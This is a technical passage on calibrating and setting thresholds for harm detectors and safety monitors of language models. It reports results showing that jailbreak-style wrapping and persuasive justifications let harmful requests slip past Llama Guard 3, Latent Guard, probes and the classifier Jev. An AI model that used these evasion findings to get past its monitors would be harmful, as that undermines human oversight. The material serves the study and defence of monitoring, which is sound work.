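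Sigmoid scaling with a positive slope, temperature scaling and beta calibration are all strictly increasing maps, which means that a higher score always gets a higher probability. For any such map $g$, a harmful score $S_H$ and a benign score $S_B$ satisfy

$$g(S_H) > g(S_B) \iff S_H > S_B, \qquad g(S_H) = g(S_B) \iff S_H = S_B .$$

The AUROC depends only on how often each of these two relations holds, so it does not change.

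The trade-off between TPR and FPR stays the same too, because flagging requests with $g(s) > g(t)$ flags exactly those with $s > t$. In the two-number example, the benign request on a harmful topic scores 7 and the harmful request on an everyday topic scores 2. Calibration might turn these scores into 60% and 10%, or 6% and 1%, but the benign request always has the higher probability.

Isotonic regression is a partial exception because it creates ties. In the example with six labels, it raises the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 by giving a harmful request the same score as the benign one that had scored just above it. This gain appears only because the same six labels are used to fit the map and to test it. On new data, ties can move the AUROC slightly in either direction. They also make it harder to set a strict threshold, since tied requests must all be flagged or all be passed. The operator can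 avoid this by setting the threshold on the original score.

Mishra and colleagues found this kind of overlap when they tested Latent Guard on harmful and harmless requests in the same jailbreak-style wrapping, such as an elaborate fictional scenario. They added the share of harmful requests it passed to the share of harmless ones it flagged, a sum that would be 1 for random guessing. Across 15 models, the sum was between 0.78 and 0.96. With Qwen3-32B, Latent Guard passed 80% of the harmful requests and flagged 3% of the harmless ones, while with Gemma-3-12B it passed 11% and flagged 79%. Moving the threshold would mostly reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

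Threshold setting is better suited to fixing a problem that Mishra and colleagues found in Llama Guard 3. When they rewrote harmful requests with a persuasive justification, the model flagged only 11% of those whose plain versions it had flagged. Yet its AUROC against ordinary harmless prompts fell by at most 0.03, so the rewritten requests still mostly ranked above the harmless ones. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it might also flag benign requests with persuasive justifications, which might score just as high. The test set had no such benign requests, so the false positive rate on them is unknown.

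### Calibrating several scores together

A learned combination of several scores can change how requests are ranked. Logistic regression on two scores is sigmoid scaling with two inputs, and a request that scores lower than another on one detector can rank higher overall because of its score on the second. The developer should fit the combination on data that includes hard negatives and that none of the detectors were trained on.

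Calibrating each detector separately can change how their average score ranks requests. Suppose one detector gives requests X and Y scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.7. X has the higher average, 0.70 compared with 0.65. If the first detector is overconfident and calibration lowers its scores to 0.6 and 0.45, the averages become 0.55 and 0.575, and Y moves ahead. Each detector still ranks X and Y in the same order as before, but the first now has less influence on the average.

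Even when two detectors are calibrated, the strength of their combined evidence depends on how much they overlap. Suppose both give a request an 80% probability of being harmful, or odds of 4 to 1, on data with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests. If their errors are independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second detector is a copy of the first, the probability is still 80%. Multiplying the odds of two near-copies therefore exaggerates the evidence, while a learned combination can estimate the overlap from labelled data.

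### Correcting for the base rate

A probability calibrated on balanced data is far too high for real traffic, where harmful requests are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of harmful examples in the calibration data and $\pi'$ the share in real traffic. The correction multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1 - p'} = \frac{p}{1 - p} \cdot \frac{\pi' / (1 - \pi')}{\pi / (1 - \pi)} .$$

A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. On balanced data, $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is 1. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, $\pi'/(1-\pi')$ is 1/999, so the new odds are 9/999 and

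$$p' = \frac{9}{9 + 999} \approx 0.9\% .$$

A request would need a score of 99.9% on the balanced scale to have an even chance of being harmful.

The default threshold of 50% is therefore rarely meaningful in deployment. Tsatsos used it for probes trained on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. Even if those probes were perfectly calibrated on that dataset, a request exactly at the threshold would have about a 0.13% chance of being harmful in traffic where one request in 1,000 is harmful.

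Corrected probabilities let an operator derive a threshold from costs. If a missed harmful request costs $C_M$ and a false alarm costs $C_F$, flagging is worthwhile when

$$p' > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M} .$$

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 1%, and the request with a corrected probability of 0.9% falls just below it. If a false alarm only sends a request to a second classifier, $C_F$ is much smaller, and so is the threshold.

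The correction subtracts the same amount from every logit, so it cannot change the ranking. It also assumes that only the proportions of harmful and benign requests differ between the calibration data and real traffic. Suppose that, in the calibration data, 18% of harmful requests and 2% of benign ones score close to 90%. If 6% of benign requests in real traffic score that high, because many users work in security, the true probability that a request with that score is harmful is 0.3%. The base-rate correction still gives 0.9%, three times the true value.

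### What calibration error measures

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into $B$ bins by their probability and compares the average prediction $\bar p_b$ in each bin with the share $\bar y_b$ of inputs there that are actually harmful:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N} \, \lvert \bar y_b - \bar p_b \rvert ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. An ECE of 0.05 means that predictions are off by 5 percentage points on average.

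The ECE weights each bin by its size, so large errors on rare inputs barely affect it. Suppose a test set has 9,900 harmless everyday requests, which the probe gives probabilities near zero, and 100 hard negatives, which it gives probabilities of 90%. The hard negatives add only 0.009 to the ECE, although the probe is badly wrong about all of them.

Errors can also cancel within a bin. If a bin contains 400 harmful requests about fraud and 100 benign ones about malware, all assigned an 80% probability of being harmful, its calibration error is zero. But the correct probability, given the topic, is 100% for the fraud requests and 0% for the malware ones. Measuring the ECE separately for each topic would reveal both errors.

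Measuring calibration on hard negatives alone would not work. They are all benign by definition, so even a perfectly calibrated probe would appear to overestimate the probability that a request is harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) at the chosen threshold is more informative for such a group.

A probe can have a low ECE and still rank requests poorly. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a probe that gives every request a probability of 0.1% has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

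In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) found the opposite combination, good ranking with poor calibration. They tried to predict when irrelevant details in physics problems would lower a model's confidence in the correct answer. They wrote groups of four problems that differed only in one such detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. A group counted as sensitive if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. The table compares four predictors for Qwen2.5-7B on 135 groups, 70 of them sensitive.

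| Predictor | AUROC | ECE | Sensitive groups missed at 10% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine features that use no activations | 0.705 | 0.106 | 86% |
| Uncertainty of the model's next token | 0.727 | 0.091 | 64% |
| Activation probe | 0.760 | 0.104 | 71% |
| Probe and nine features combined | 0.772 | 0.171 | 71% |

The combination had the highest AUROC and the worst calibration. It also missed as many sensitive groups at 10% FPR as the probe alone, so its better overall ranking did not help at that threshold. The poor calibration may be easier to fix, since a strictly increasing map could lower the ECE without changing the ranking.

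These differences are uncertain. The 95% interval for the AUROC gained by adding the probe to the nine features just includes zero, and the probe's own ECE was 0.093 in one run and 0.104 in another. The task is also only an analogy for harm detection. The results show that adding predictors can improve ranking while worsening calibration, but not how often this happens with harmful requests.

### Calibrated cosine similarity

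Several anchor methods score a request by the cosine between its activation and a reference. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, tested whether such cosines are comparable across models. The study used six text encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector, and pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, but their cosines fell in very different ranges. People rated 24.5% of the test pairs at least 0.8. One encoder gave 17.5% of the pairs a cosine of at least 0.8, and another gave 84.5% of them a cosine that high.

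Tacheny then fitted sigmoid, beta and isotonic maps from cosine similarity to human rating on 5,749 pairs, separately for each encoder, and tested them on 1,379 others. Calibration reduced the ECE, which here compares scores with average ratings, from 0.042–0.359 to 0.013–0.039. Before calibration, people had rated 29% to 73% of the pairs that scored at least 0.8 that high. After calibration, the share was between 79% and 86% for every encoder.

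The choice of calibration map mattered only for the most similar pairs. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the fitted sigmoid has a maximum value below 1. No pair reached a calibrated score of 0.9 with the sigmoid, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted none of them.

The calibrated values did not carry over to two other datasets, where people had rated how related the sentences were instead of how similar. The ECE rose to between 0.064 and 0.140. For three of the six encoders, the calibrated scores were less accurate on both datasets than the original cosines. The encoders' scores still agreed better than before calibration.

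For anchor methods, this suggests that a cosine threshold chosen for one model should not be reused on another. Latent Guard's results on jailbreak-style requests are consistent with this: the same threshold of zero flagged 3% of harmless requests with one model and 79% with another. Calibration could make those rates more similar. But unlike text encoders, which already rank sentence pairs well, Latent Guard gives harmful and harmless requests heavily overlapping scores, and calibrating a single score cannot fix that.

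### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

Two monitors are hard to compare if one flags more of everything. To avoid this, Mishra and colleagues counted how many benign prompts each of 15 models refused, then set each monitor's threshold to flag the same number of benign prompts. The monitor that caught more harmful prompts was then better at that false-alarm rate.

The test set had 1,712 harmful prompts reworded to look benign and 536 benign prompts reworded to look harmful. Of the benign prompts, 300 had jailbreak-style wrapping and 236 were everyday instructions with one or two words changed to sound alarming, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The typical model refused 4.5% of the benign prompts. The table gives the median share of harmful prompts caught at that same false-positive rate.

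| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the instruction | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of the instruction | 31% |
| Small neural network, end of the instruction | 36% |
| Text classifier using word frequencies | 24% |
| Text classifier using sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, end of the chat template | 44% |

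All of the activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on prompts similar to the training data, so those scores did not predict these results. None of the three monitors that read activations at the end of the instruction was reliably better than the model's refusal. The neural network had the highest median of the three, but it was clearly better than refusal in only two models and clearly worse in two others. Latent Guard did better at the end of the template, but its scores there mostly track refusal, so it is a poor independent check on the model.

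Developers would not normally have labels for the traffic a monitor will face, so Mishra and colleagues also set thresholds on ordinary benign prompts, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. They then applied these thresholds to the reworded prompts. Latent Guard flagged 30% to 40% of the reworded benign prompts, depending on its training set, while a linear probe flagged 35% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 37%. The probe also flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreak prompts that the model had answered, which would have looked like excellent resistance to jailbreaks without the benign comparison.

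A threshold set on one type of hard negative did not keep false alarms low on another. When the researchers set it using only benign prompts with alarming words, the linear probe's detection rate for harmful prompts was 47 percentage points higher than refusal's at the same false-alarm rate. But at that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of the benign prompts with jailbreak-style wrapping, compared with 4% for refusal. When they set the threshold on the wrapped prompts instead, the probe's detection rate was 8 points lower than refusal's. These hard negatives differ from harmful requests in topic, so the results do not show how the monitors would handle legitimate questions about dangerous subjects.

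### One threshold or one for each topic

When benign requests on different topics score at different levels, a separate threshold for each topic can help. In the earlier example with two matched pairs, the malware requests scored 11 and 7 and the requests about picking locks scored 5 and 1. No single threshold classifies all four correctly, but thresholds of 9 for malware and 3 for locks do. Using them is the same as subtracting a different number from the scores on each topic. This changes how requests on different topics rank against each other, so the invariance proof doesn't apply.

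Schwarz's matched pairs give a rough idea of how much separate thresholds for each topic could help. A threshold's performance within a topic depends on how well the probe ranks harmful requests above benign ones on that topic. This can be roughly approximated by how often the probe ranked a harmful request above its benign partner after Schwarz shuffled the partners within each category of request. The result was close to the AUROC across all requests (0.712 compared with 0.701 for the Llama probe, and 0.880 compared with 0.860 for Qwen 2.5 32B), so separate thresholds for each category would have gained very little. Both probes ranked the original, more closely matched pairs better, but setting a threshold for every topic that narrow would be impractical.

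An AUROC calculated across all topics can also be misleading if the share of harmful requests differs between them. In the physics study, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.820 on 15 new groups of problems, but only 0.667 and 0.688 within the two types of irrelevant detail in that test. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar explain that the probe gave higher scores to the type in which 8 of 10 groups were sensitive than to the type in which 2 of 5 were. A test set in which most malware requests were harmful and most cooking requests were benign would inflate a harm probe's AUROC in the same way.

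The main drawback of topic-specific thresholds is that they need more labelled data. An operator can set a global threshold with very few labels. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of traffic is almost entirely benign, so the share of requests flagged is nearly an upper limit on the FPR. On a dangerous topic, the share of harmful requests is unknown and may be large, so someone has to label them. Each topic needs its own labelled benign requests, and enough harmful ones to check that the threshold still catches them.

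The system also has to classify the topic correctly. If it classifies the harmful request about locks as a malware request, it compares its score of 5 with the malware threshold of 9 and lets the request through.

### How many benign examples a threshold needs

Suppose a probe flags none of $m$ independent benign requests at a threshold fixed in advance. If its true FPR were $\alpha$, the chance of this would be $(1 - \alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the FPR is below $\alpha$, the developer needs that chance to be at most 5%, which gives

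$$m \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - \alpha)} .$$

| FPR to rule out | Benign examples needed with no false positives |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1% requires 299 benign requests if the probe flags none of them, and 473 if it flags one. Schwarz's main cohort has 70 benign requests, so even a result with no false positives could only show that the rate is below about 4.2%.

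Gao uses the same reasoning to choose a threshold from benign scores. With 299 examples, the threshold for an FPR of 1% has to be the highest benign score. With 1,000 examples, it can be the fifth highest, with four scores above it. If the threshold were instead set so that ten of the 1,000 scored above it, because ten is 1%, the true FPR would exceed 1% more than half the time.

The examples must be independent. Ten paraphrases of one request, or ten checks during one agent task, do not count as ten examples. One of Gao's tests, on an agent that operates business software, had only 23 independent benign cases, too few to certify even a 10% FPR. The system therefore set no threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao does not count the resulting FPR of zero as a success.

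Setting a separate threshold for each topic multiplies these requirements. With 43 topics, as in Schwarz's reference collection, a developer would need at least 12,857 labelled benign requests to establish an FPR below 1% on each. Each of the 43 limits would then have a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the developer would need 673 requests per topic, or 28,939 in total.

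### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate and need no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The developer collects the scores of $m$ benign requests and sorts them from lowest to highest. For a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

$$k = \lceil (m + 1)(1 - \alpha) \rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the new benign request comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any position among the $m + 1$ scores. The chance that it lands above the threshold is therefore at most $\alpha$.

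For a rate of 1%, this method needs only 99 benign examples, with the highest score as the threshold. That is fewer than 299 because the guarantee is weaker. The true FPR is at most 1% on average over all the sets of 99 examples that the developer might have drawn, but for any one set it has a 37% chance of being above 1%. Using 299 examples reduces that chance to 5%.

The guarantee also applies only to benign traffic as a whole, not to each topic. If 2% of benign requests are about computer security and the system flags half of them but no other benign requests, the overall FPR is 1%. Applying the method separately to each topic would prevent this, but every topic would again need its own benign examples. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many harmful requests the probe catches.

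When the benign traffic changes, the guarantee no longer holds, because a new request is no longer equally likely to take any position among the old scores. For example, requests from new customers who ask about malware would tend to score near the top. If only the mix of topics has changed and the operator knows the new proportions, reweighting the old examples to match can approximately restore the guarantee. Reweighting cannot help with a type of request that the old examples do not include.

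In Gao's test of a monitor for planted instructions, thresholds from a similar rule based on sorted benign scores were meant to keep false alarms to 10% of cases, but the rates on the test cases were 18.7% and 20.0% for the two main monitors. The increase was much larger in the tests with reworded prompts, from about 1% to between 30% and 40%. Schwarz's thresholds from a varied reference collection also produced far more false alarms on matched pairs than on validation data.

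Changes in the computing setup are a much smaller threat to a fixed threshold. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) varied the batch size and numerical precision of three language models while probes classified film reviews and spam messages. Only 0.076% of the probes' decisions on prompts changed. Decisions on generated text changed far more often, but mainly because small rounding differences led the model to write different words.

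### A model trained to give calibrated probabilities

None of the results so far comes from a probe or guard model that researchers calibrated and then tested on hard negatives. The nearest test is of Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. TypeSafe says it trained Jev with reinforcement learning to make its probabilities match actual outcomes on average. Mishra and colleagues gave Jev a written definition of harm with a few examples and ran it on their reworded prompts.

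Jev reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.81 for Llama Guard 3 and at most 0.84 for the activation monitors. When its threshold was set to match the false-alarm rate of the models' own refusals, it caught 67% of harmful prompts. At its own threshold, it flagged 5% of the harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping and let through 11% of the harmful ones.

These results do not show that calibration was responsible. The developer has not published Jev's size or training data, and a larger or better-trained model could rank requests more accurately whether or not its probabilities are calibrated. Mishra and colleagues did not report Jev's calibration error on these prompts. Adding a persuasive justification also reversed Jev's decision on 46% of the harmful requests it had caught without one.
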